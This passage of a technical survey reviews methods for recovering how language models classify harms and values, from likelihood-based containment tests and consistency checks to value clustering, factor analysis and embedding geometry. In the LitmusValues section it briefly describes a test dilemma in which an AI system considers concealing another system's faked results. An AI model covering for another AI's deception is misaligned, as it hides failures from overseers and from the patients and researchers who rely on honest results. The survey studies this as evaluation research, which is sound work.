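Asking the model to choose between two statements may work better still. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* tested models on which word in a sentence should carry the stress, and found that choosing between two sentences generally gave more accurate results than judging each one alone, especially in larger models. To test harms, a researcher could ask the model whether "all blackmail is coercion" or "all coercion is blackmail" is the better statement. The statements should be presented in both orders, because models often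 favour an option for its position.

### Comparing likelihoods without asking

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, proposed a test that contains no question. They represent a text by how likely the model finds each possible continuation of it. The score of a continuation $t$, made of tokens $a_1$ to $a_m$, after a text $s$ is

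$$M_s(t) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\right)^{1/m}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, used here for the same reason as with long labels. To compare two sentences $u$ and $v$:

1. Sample 20 continuations of each sentence, up to 20 tokens long, at temperature 1.
2. Score all 40 continuations twice, once after $u$ and once after $v$.
3. For each continuation, keep the lower of its two scores. These form the pointwise minimum, $M_u \wedge M_v$, which is high only where both sentences make the continuation likely.
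4. Measure how far each sentence's scores lie from the minimum, using the average absolute difference between logarithms, $d$.

If $M_v$ were below $M_u$ on every continuation, the minimum would simply be $M_v$ and its distance from $M_v$ would be zero. Real scores are never that tidy, so the test asks which sentence lies closer. Writing $W$ for the pointwise minimum, $v$'s continuations count as contained in $u$'s when

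$$d(M_v, W) < d(M_u, W).$$

Single words require a different source of text, because they can appear anywhere in a sentence and a model generates text only forwards. Liu and colleagues took up to 100 passages containing each word from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored every passage with each of the two words in the original word's position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "The ___ was reported on Monday" scores 0.20 with "crime" and 0.05 with "fraud". "The ___ involved forged cheques" scores 0.10 with "crime" and 0.20 with "fraud". The minimum is 0.05 for the first passage and 0.10 for the second. Fraud's average distance from these minimums is (0 + log 2)/2 = 0.35, and crime's is (log 4 + 0)/2 = 0.69. Fraud is closer, so the test classifies it as the narrower word.

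The published results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models ranged from GPT-2 to the first LLaMA. On pairs of sentences where one follows from the other, the test identified which one follows 15.7% more accurately than chance and 9.3% more accurately than simpler likelihood comparisons. On 166 word pairs from WordNet, it was right about 63 to 68% of the time, which is 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points better than chance. The words came from branches such as puppy–dog–canine and brunch–meal–food, and none of them were harms or values.

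The test also works only if one of the two concepts contains the other. Applied to "fraud" and "lying", it would identify one as broader even if the model treated them as only partly overlapping. A researcher therefore has to establish first that one concept contains the other, for instance by asking the model.

A more serious problem is that the test picks as broader whichever word makes the passages more likely on average. On every passage the minimum equals one of the two scores, so the difference between the two distances is exactly the difference between the two words' average log scores. This favors common words, as Bott and colleagues' tests did. Liu and colleagues report their gain over chance but not over a frequency baseline, so word frequency may explain much of it. A sensible control would be to compare the two words on unrelated passages first and subtract any difference.

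### Why the order reverses between words and sentences

A narrower word's scores should lie below a broader word's. The order is reversed for sentences, so if sentence $u$ implies sentence $v$, the scores of $v$, the less specific sentence, should lie below those of $u$.

The test works for words because a broader word fits wherever a narrower one refers to a particular case. A writer who says "The dog is barking" could also have said "The animal is barking". In general statements, the narrower word can replace the broader one, so "Any dog is an animal" allows "Any German Shepherd is an animal". Liu and colleagues suggest that the test still succeeds because references to particular cases are more common than general statements.

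For sentences, the reasoning is based on consequences. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" implies "A dog is barking", so whatever follows from the second sentence also follows from the first. For example, "Therefore, I can't sleep" can continue either. If every continuation were a consequence, the less specific sentence's continuations would be a subset of the more specific one's. But many continuations aren't consequences, and "The dog's name is Spot" suits only the second sentence. The argument therefore holds only if consequences are common enough to outweigh such continuations.

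Both arguments depend on how people write, so harms call for caution. Laws and moral rules contain many general statements, such as "theft is punishable by a fine", where a narrower word can replace the broader one. On such text, the word test could be weaker or even get the direction of containment wrong.

Another likelihood test did turn out to point the wrong way. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, examined a test built on the idea that people avoid saying what they have already implied. Few people write "I have two cats. I have a cat." The test computes

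$$\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} - \log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability of sentence $x$ followed by $y$, and "end" marks the end of the text. A value near zero means that $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as after itself, so $x$ should imply $y$, and higher values should mean that it doesn't.

On four large collections of sentence pairs, higher values were associated with implication instead, so the test beat chance only with its sign reversed. The original sign worked better, however, for sentences joined by "and" or "or". Merrill and colleagues then looked for redundancy in real text. The preceding five sentences implied between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source, while the theory allowed roughly one in 22,000. People repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. Anyone using a likelihood test on harms should therefore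 check its direction on pairs from similar text whose answers are known.

### Where asking and likelihoods disagree

*The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) applied both methods to parts and wholes, a relation that also runs one way. The researchers asked "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and, if the model was right, "Is the car a part of the wheel?" They counted a pair as known only if both answers were correct. Two versions of Llama 2 7B scored around chance or well below it. Both models gave the correct sentence a higher probability than its reversal about 75% of the time. The probability test is slightly easier, because guessing would score 50% on it and only 25% on the paired questions. Even so, the small models' probabilities contained information about direction that their answers did not.

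Larger models tend to be more accurate when asked a question than when scored on their probabilities. In Song and colleagues' grammar tests, the reverse held only for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. *Prompts and probabilities* found that asking also works better with unusual text. Its author, Robert Pasternak, marked stressed words with capitals or italics, and some of the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose. When he replaced the usual marks with random symbols, accuracy fell proportionally more on probabilities than on choices. Pasternak argues that models rarely generate such marks unprompted, which makes the probabilities less reliable, whereas a question puts the marks in the input.

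Harmful text may cause a similar problem, because developers train assistants not to write it. Likelihood tests on harms are therefore probably more reliable on base models, as harm trees are.

When the methods disagree, neither result is automatically the model's real taxonomy. Direct questions measure how the model classifies when asked, while likelihoods measure which words and sentences it treats as fitting the same text. If a developer writes "refuse to help with coercion" in a model's instructions, the answer to "Is blackmail coercion?" is probably more relevant than the likelihood, because the model has to interpret "coercion" to follow the instruction. That remains a guess until someone compares both measures with what the model refuses.

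### Three checks on the answers

A single yes is weak evidence of containment, because models sometimes answer yes just because the question suggests it. A set of related questions is harder to pass by accident. The probabilities below are invented, and "Rule 12" is a made-up rule that the model has no information about.

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Is shoplifting a kind of theft? | 0.97 |
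| Is theft a kind of shoplifting? | 0.20 |
| Is theft a kind of property crime? | 0.90 |
| Is shoplifting a kind of property crime? | 0.60 |
| Is fraud a kind of theft? | 0.15 |
| Rule 12 covers all theft. Does it cover shoplifting? | 0.95 |
| Rule 12 covers all theft. Does it cover fraud? | 0.55 |

**Asymmetry** requires that if A is a kind of B, and the two aren't synonyms, B is not a kind of A. The example passes, with 0.97 in one direction and 0.20 in the other. Real models often fail on less familiar material. In the part–whole study, GPT-4 answered both directions correctly for only 69% of pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that includes many technical parts, compared with 81% for parts it had listed itself. Activations also carry some information about direction. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes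 to distinguish pairs such as dog–animal from pairs such as dog–beagle, along with synonyms, opposites and unrelated words. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified 75% of the pairs that ended in the broader word and 84% of those that ended in the narrower one.

**Transitivity** requires that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. All three relevant answers in the table are above 0.5, so each counts as a yes and the model passes. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, graded version, which treats the answers as independent and computes the probability that they don't break the rule. The rule breaks only when both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the result here is 1 − 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.65. Three coin flips would score 0.875. The example does worse than chance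 by this measure because the model gives the premises much higher probabilities than the conclusion.

Richardson and colleagues tested 12 base models on statements such as "a golden retriever is a dog", "every dog is a mammal" and "a golden retriever is a mammal", and counted how often each model beat the coin-flip score. The smallest Gemma 3 model did so on 81.0% of examples and the largest on 40.4%. Llama and Qwen models also generally got worse with size. The test uses next-word probabilities, adjusted for the number of plausible continuations, and larger models tended to give the specific word ("dog") more probability relative to the general one ("mammal"). This competition between labels probably explains much of the decline, so the results don't show that larger models reason worse. Separate yes-or-no questions would avoid the competition.

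Recent models handle chains of stated facts well. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were at least 94% accurate on chains of "in front of" and "behind" up to length 128, and about 77% at length 1,024. A harm taxonomy has perhaps four levels, so chain length should not be the obstacle.

Wording is a bigger concern. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rephrased 350 logic problems in equivalent ways. GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, solved 98.9% of the originals but was consistent across all versions of only 60.3%. It did worst on the contrapositive, which turns "all blackmail is coercion" into "whatever isn't coercion isn't blackmail". The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6%.

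**Inheritance** requires that whatever is true of a whole category is also true of its members. A survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), describes a failure from 2022 in which a question-answering model answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) used a nonsense property so that models couldn't rely on known facts. They asked, for example, whether corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with a true member, and the other half used non-members, both similar and dissimilar.

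Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters correctly judged whether a property of one concept applied to another on 79 to 90% of pairs. The probability they gave to "yes" also rose with the similarity of the two concepts, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 on a similarity measure based on human judgments. This is partly because members tend to resemble their category, but similarity also explained many of the errors. For example, models wrongly extended a property of birds to bees, which are close to birds on this measure.

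The table shows the same pattern for harms. The model correctly applies rule 12 to shoplifting, but it also gives a 0.55 probability that the rule covers fraud, after answering no when asked whether fraud is theft. If a real model did this, it could extend a developer's rule about theft to fraud because the two are similar, and the containment question alone would not have predicted that. A model could also fail to apply the rule to an unusual kind of theft, such as underpaying staff.

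A model can pass such checks and still apply a concept incorrectly, because they test only consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models generate material about a concept and then judge it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models scored 0.89 for accepting a single valid example they had given and 0.60 for lists of examples. In a separate medical test, the more self-consistent models also repeated more of the errors that physicians had confirmed.

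### Why moral concepts are harder than birds

A researcher often has no answer key for these tests, because nobody has settled whether all blackmail is coercion, or whether underpaying staff is theft, in the way biologists have settled that a robin is a bird. Models don't share an obvious scheme either. When *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked eight models to arrange 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions, some models separated positive from negative concepts, while others separated personal character from justice, or what is permitted from what is required. For contested pairs, a researcher could compare the probability that the model answers yes with the share of people who answer yes.

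*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) found that models often declined to call a word moral or immoral and said that it depended on context. Asked about "loud shouting", ChatGPT said it depended on the situation and manner, even after being shown two examples of direct verdicts. Scoring only yes against no, as *MoVa* does with 1 and 0, gives a usable number but hides how much probability went to "it depends". That share is worth reporting because it may be the best sign that the model treats a boundary as unclear.

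Exceptions complicate inheritance tests in particular. "Theft is taking property without permission" should apply to every theft, but "theft is wrong" is a generalization like "birds fly", which most people accept even though penguins can't fly. If a model's outputs condemn theft in general but excuse a starving person who steals bread, they aren't necessarily inconsistent. An inheritance test should therefore use properties that hold for every member of a concept, such as being covered by a rule that explicitly has no exceptions. Moral verdicts need a separate test based on human judgments of which exceptions are reasonable.

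Words such as "cruel" raise another difficulty because they describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these thick concepts and disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives "generous" and "selfish" as examples: each can describe whether someone shares food and also praise or blame them. The annotation guide in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) lists "cruel" as a violation of care, but treats "wrong" and "bad" as thin words, which express a judgment without naming a particular moral concern.

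If a model agrees that cruelty is a kind of wrongdoing, it may only be repeating the condemnation built into the word. A fairer test would also describe the conduct neutrally, as "causing an animal pain for amusement", and check whether the answer stays the same. Likelihood tests have a similar problem. "Cruel" and "strict" may suit the same facts, but the model will assign "cruel" a higher probability in an angry passage and "strict" a higher one in an admiring passage, so the scores reflect both the type of conduct and the writer's attitude to it.

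The closest experiment on moral concepts tests ranking instead of containment. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories that violated different principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, and measured the probability that the model would choose each story as morally worse. They checked transitivity in 60 sets of choices, each from one model at one level of severity, with the stories in one order. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets when a preference only had to reach 50%, but in only 8 sets when it had to reach 90%. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

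When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their answers steadier. But averaging could mislead in the same way with "kind of" questions, so a researcher should run the three checks on each wording and order separately before averaging.

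## Clustering the values that models express

Clustering starts from text the model has written, so it can reveal values that researchers didn't think to list. Co-occurrence trees and containment tests can't do this because they start from labels a researcher has already chosen. To cluster values, researchers collect outputs, extract a short term for each value they find, turn the terms into embeddings and group similar ones. They name the groups, then combine them into larger groups to produce a tree with broad categories at the top.

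### From conversations to 3,307 values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, applied this method to conversations between the public and Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the replies in 91% of them.
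2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed conversations that relied mainly on facts, such as a question about a capital city. This left 308,210.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and listed the values in the assistant's replies, using one to four words for each. If a user complained that their role at work was a bad match and the reply suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".
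4. An embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turned the 3,307 distinct values into embeddings, and an algorithm called k-means sorted them into neighbourhoods.
5. The program proposed broader categories for each neighbourhood, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refined them and removed duplicates. The program then assigned each value to the most suitable category, and repeated steps 4 and 5 on the categories themselves. This gave levels of 266, 26 and finally five categories.
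6. The researchers reviewed every category and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear or inaccurate.

K-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

| Top category | Share of all value mentions | Examples of groups inside it |
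|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Business effectiveness, efficiency |
| Epistemic (about knowledge and evidence) | 22.2% | Critical thinking, clarity and precision |
| Social | 21.4% | Community bonds, cultural respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Security and stability, professional ethics |
| Personal | 11.1% | Artistic expression, personal growth |

Five values (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) account for nearly 24% of all mentions.

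Six people checked the extraction step on 80 conversations and found that it matched their judgment in 79 of them (98.8%). They thought of the values they would have listed, then checked whether the model's list covered these without reading too much into the text. This is good evidence that the labels aren't invented, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests. Nobody measured whether two reviewers would agree, and the conversations came from user feedback rather than the random sample. The check also didn't test the clustering. A reviewer can agree that a reply shows "patient autonomy" without agreeing that this value belongs in the same group as "team autonomy".

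### How the values change with context

Huang and colleagues then tested which values appeared more often in particular kinds of task than chance would predict. These included "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. Claude expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time when it supported the user's values, but only 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted them, which it did in 3% of conversations. When users valued "rule-breaking", Claude tended to express "ethical integrity" or "harm prevention".

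The shares in the table therefore depend on what people used Claude for that week. "Academic rigor" was among the most common values for Claude 3 Opus, but writing academic papers was also its most common task. Comparing models on the same task partly separates the effect of the model from the effect of the task. In creative writing, Opus strongly supported the user's values in 58.7% of conversations, compared with 37.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the difference between the models probably comes from the models themselves.

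### Whose categories are they?

The main objection to this method is that the tree may reflect the tools that built it instead of the model under study. This is largely true of the grouping step, because k-means receives a list of terms without any information about how Claude used them. If another company's assistant expressed the same 3,307 values but treated honesty as a form of kindness, and so was honest only when the truth was pleasant, the embeddings would be identical and the procedure would produce much the same tree.

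The tree sorts the values Claude expresses, but it is not evidence of how Claude groups them. Its upper levels may come closer to a stated taxonomy, because Claude 3.5 Haiku helped write the categories, but they reflect only how one model categorized a list of words.

A different weakness of the extraction step is that its results depend on the prompt. In one example, a user asked an assistant to shorten the titles of products such as fake desserts. With the main prompt, the extractor found four values in the replies: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. With a second prompt, which asked only for values the assistant had stated, it found none. The extractor can also confuse a text's values with the assistant's. If a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" shapes the reply, but it's unclear whether to attribute that value to Claude.

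Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's replies, but add that it may also understand the principles behind them better. The extractor found different values in Opus and Sonnet, so its results don't simply reflect its own preferences.

Naming the categories also involves interpretation. The tree has a group for "compliance and accountability" under practical values and another for "legal and regulatory compliance" under protective values, so a small change in the procedure might have moved either one. Huang and colleagues report that every value in Schwartz's theory has an equivalent in their tree. This is weak evidence that the two structures agree, because almost any list of human values would have equivalents among more than 3,000 labels.

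One could test the grouping directly by repeating the procedure with other extractors and embedding models and counting how many pairs of values stay in the same cluster. Huang and colleagues describe only one embedding model and one set of levels. Even if the grouping stayed the same under every change, it might reflect only what the words generally mean. The ValueMap project found that embeddings of value descriptions poorly predict how training on one value affects others.

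### What the number of clusters changes

The user of K-means has to choose how many groups it makes. The algorithm is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups. The earlier explanation of cosine similarity used three invented embeddings, with fraud at (3, 4), theft at (4, 3) and lying at (0, 5). With one group, the total for these points is 10.7. With two groups, fraud and theft share a centre, lying has its own, and the total drops to 1. With three groups, the total is zero because each point is its own centre.

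More groups can always fit at least as well, so fit alone can't determine the right number. Analysts often look for the point where adding a group stops helping much, which here is two groups. Huang and colleagues instead specified five top categories and four levels in advance, so the number of domains is a design choice rather than a finding about Claude's values. Their formula for spacing the levels evenly would give about 380 and 44 groups at the two middle levels, but they ended up with 266 and 26, probably because the procedure merged duplicates.

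The level of the tree matters as much as the number of clusters. "Patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" are separate values at the bottom level. One level up, they are all "autonomy", and at the top they are in the personal category, which also includes romantic love. A developer using the tree to predict whether training on patient autonomy would affect team autonomy could get either answer, depending on the level they chose.

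### Grouping values that vary together

Factor analysis groups values by how their scores vary instead of by what their names mean. Researchers score many subjects on many values, then look for a few hidden factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. In matrix form,

$$X = F\Lambda^T + \varepsilon,$$

where each row of $X$ holds one subject's scores, $F$ holds the subjects' positions on the factors, and $\varepsilon$ is what the factors leave unexplained. The entries of $\Lambda$ are called loadings, and they show how strongly each value depends on each factor. Suppose four models receive these invented scores:

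| Model | Honesty | Deception | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Honesty has a correlation of 0.8 with punctuality and −1 with deception. Factor analysis would put all three on one factor, with a negative loading for deception. Embeddings often place opposites close together, so clustering by meaning might group honesty with deception and put punctuality elsewhere.

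Factor analysis has the advantage of forming the groups from the models' behaviour. But it only describes differences between models, so if every model were equally honest, honesty would correlate with nothing, even if each model closely connected it with other values.

An early attempt, ValueLex, combined both techniques. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, asked more than 30 models to list their values, using 15 wordings of the prompt and various settings, and counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent. The 525 respondents produced 43,884 words, 197 of them distinct. Factor analysis grouped words that appeared in the same answers, k-means refined the groups using embeddings, and GPT-4 named them. The three resulting dimensions were competence, character and integrity.

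Base models gave a more varied set of 564 words, which formed four dimensions resembling Schwartz's broadest groups. Biedma and colleagues conclude that base models absorb human values from their training text and that later training replaces these with more specialised ones. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues "List your values:" as a person on the internet might. One LLaMA model's list included family, work, money, health and faith. In either case, ValueLex recovered the taxonomy that models state, so its results have all the problems of asking models about themselves.

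In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that words in the same list need not vary together. Models may list both honesty and creativity simply because such lists usually include both. To test this, they matched ValueLex's words to Schwartz's ten values and found that the correlations mostly contradicted the circle in which he arranges them. The objection is sound, but the test assumes that models' values should follow the circle, and such studies are partly meant to establish whether they do.

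Their own method scores what models write when asked for advice. They extracted values from existing collections of model outputs and removed near-duplicates, which left 123. They then gave 33 models 21 different prompts each, making 693 subjects, and had every subject answer 123 questions. Another model scored the answers for each value. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that looks for the weighted sums of scores that vary most, gave five factors:

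- social responsibility, such as equity and empathy
- risk-taking, such as boldness and adventure
- rule-following, such as order and prudence
- self-competence, such as confidence and achievement
- rationality, such as objectivity and logic

The number of factors, five, was again partly a choice. The variation explained by each extra factor levelled off at the fifth or sixth. Ye and colleagues removed some values that didn't fit clearly, then kept five factors because those were reliable.

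These factors show how differently the two approaches can group values. "Stability" and "safety" load on the risk-taking factor, at −0.70 and −0.65, because subjects that favour adventure tend to score low on both. Huang and colleagues' tree, by contrast, puts "security and stability" under protective values. "Knowledge" loads on social responsibility, although its meaning is closer to rationality.

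The prompts may have shaped the factors, however. Twenty of the 21 prompts came from Rozen and colleagues' work on Schwartz's values, and each steered the model towards a particular value. A model told to value excitement will probably score higher on adventure, boldness and change together, so the risk-taking factor may partly reflect how models play an excitement-seeking character. Ye and colleagues reply that steering doesn't affect which values go together, and that their factors correlate only weakly or moderately with Schwartz's values. But risk-taking has strong negative correlations with security (−0.78) and conformity (−0.72).

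They also tested the five factors against Schwartz's theory in three ways:

| Test | Five factors | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the scores (comparative fit index, 1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy in predicting which of two models is safer | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |
| Harmlessness after training towards target values (higher is better) | −1.26 | not tested | −1.40 |

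The five factors do better in each comparison, but none of the structures fits well, because all of them fall below the fit index of 0.90 that researchers usually want. The first comparison also favours the five factors because they were derived from half of the same set of measurements, whereas the values in each of Schwartz's categories were selected from the 123 with an embedding model. On another measure of fit, the five factors did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz. The safety results overlap heavily. The five factors may suit these models somewhat better than Schwartz's values do, but the tests don't establish that models have a different value structure from people.

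### Sorting values into preset categories

A researcher can avoid having to choose clusters by fixing the categories in advance. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test built around 16 value categories, including privacy, truthfulness and care, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote dilemmas with two possible actions, identified the values behind each action, and assigned each value to a category. In one dilemma, an AI system must decide whether to conceal another system's faked results to protect medical trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice counts as a win for the categories behind the chosen action, and a model's choices over 3,000 dilemmas produce a ranking of the categories.

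The value rankings inferred from the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rank correlations of −0.12 and −0.32, respectively, with the rankings the models gave when asked directly. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in the rankings inferred from their choices.

A fixed list makes studies easier to compare, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reused the same 16 categories to rank values in its experiments. But researchers can't use a fixed list to discover a missing category, or to find that a model treats two categories as one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigns the values to categories, whichever model is being tested. Human reviewers gave an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the extracted values supported each action, but this rating doesn't measure whether each value went into the right category.

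The same weakness affects some of the predictions. Actions linked to truthfulness were only 0.22 times as likely to involve seeking power as other actions. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied both labels, so the figure may partly reflect which labels it tends to use together. A comparison with HarmBench, a separate test of whether models assist with harmful requests, avoids this problem. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy tended to behave more safely (a rank correlation of 0.51), and those with higher ratings for care tended to behave less safely (−0.48). Six of the 16 categories had statistically significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. Many of the models belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 28 independent cases.

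### What value rankings predict about behaviour

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) sampled 150,000 pairs of values from the *Values in the Wild* list and had models write requests that brought each pair into conflict. For example, a request for an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, sets "responsible creativity" against "moral instruction". Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

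The main aim was to find flaws in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Five OpenAI models all broke OpenAI's spec on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Many of these cases involved conflicting principles, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. The three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the violations are debatable.

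Zhang and colleagues also matched the values in each model's answers to the 26 middle categories of the *Values in the Wild* tree. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini models favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The objection about borrowed categories is stronger here because these categories came from Claude's conversations. A value that only Grok expresses would have to go into the nearest of these categories.

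In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim used 43,960 of these requests to rank 3,302 values for each model. The ranking gives each value a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, so the formula predicts that dramatic craft will win more than 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap between the two values was only 1.73, so the predicted win rate is 85%. An extra term in the formula adjusts for requests worded to favour one of the values.

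Tim fitted the rankings on 90% of the requests and used them to predict the winning value in the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models may have scored low because they have no stable ranking, since the formula assumes that preferences are transitive and don't depend on context. The data may also be too thin, since each value appears in only about 27 requests on average.

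The rankings partly carried over to longer conversations. Tim used Petri, a tool in which one AI agent tests another over many turns, on four models and 20 pairs of values. The models also usually favored the value with the higher strength in these conversations, though GPT-4.1-mini did so less reliably. The pairs had large predicted gaps, so this was a fairly easy test.

The rankings didn't predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to include values that a model ranked highly, such as academic excellence for Grok-4, but this generally didn't change whether the model refused. Grok-4 accepted more of the rewritten requests in one subset, though that may have been chance. Tim suggests that training has given models something like fixed rules about refusing, which override their other preferences. His result is compatible with the HarmBench correlations because those compare different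 models, while he changed the wording of requests to the same model. A value ranking might therefore help identify the safer of two models without showing which requests either one will refuse.

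## How hierarchies appear inside the model

A taxonomy recovered from a model's output probabilities can differ from one recovered from the activations used to compute them, because different activations can produce identical outputs.

### The link between activations and outputs

A model's last layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the text so far. The model also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

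$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the vector for text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the vector for token $y$.

Suppose a text has the vector (2, 1), "fraud" has (1, 0) and "theft" has (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so if these were the only tokens, "fraud" would get a probability of 0.73 and "theft" 0.27. The cosine similarity between the two token vectors is 0, which suggests the model represents fraud and theft as unrelated.

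Suppose a second model gives "theft" the vector (1, 1) and changes every text vector $(a, b)$ to $(a, b-a)$. Our text becomes (2, −1), and its scores are still 2 and 1. The scores for every other text also stay the same, but the cosine similarity between fraud and theft is now 0.71. No test of outputs could distinguish the two models, even though their token vectors imply different taxonomies.

The problem also affects models whose outputs are only approximately equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have very similar output distributions, by a standard measure, but dissimilar internal representations. Anyone who measures angles between a model's vectors therefore has to justify the coordinates they use.

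### A child concept as its parent plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, subtract the average token vector from every token vector, then rescale the results so that they vary equally in all directions. They define a concept such as "animal" by the set of tokens that name animals, and count "mammal" as narrower because its tokens are a subset of these.

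They then look for a vector that, when added to the text vector, makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one kind of animal and another. This requires "dog" and "owl" to have the same score on the animal vector. From this, they prove that the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

For example, let animal be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1). Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector because their dot product is zero. Going from mammal to bird changes the second and third numbers but leaves the first, which marks animals, at 1. The cosine similarity between mammal and animal is 0.71. The siblings mammal and bird have a similarity of 0.5 because they share their parent's vector.

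Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, mainly in the small model Gemma 2B. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero, as predicted, but far from zero when they paired children with random parents.

Part of this pattern could come from the method. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the differences were still perpendicular, because each child's words were still a subset of its parent's. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The pattern disappeared for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones, so it does depend on what the words mean.

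Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the text vectors raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the direction did affect many individual reptile-mammal pairs. The size of each change depends only on the token vectors and the added direction, not on the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's earlier layers use the hierarchy.

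*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same pattern throughout the layers. The cosine between child and parent vectors averaged 0.72, and the difference between the two vectors was nearly orthogonal to the parent (cosine about zero).

### The same geometry from word counts

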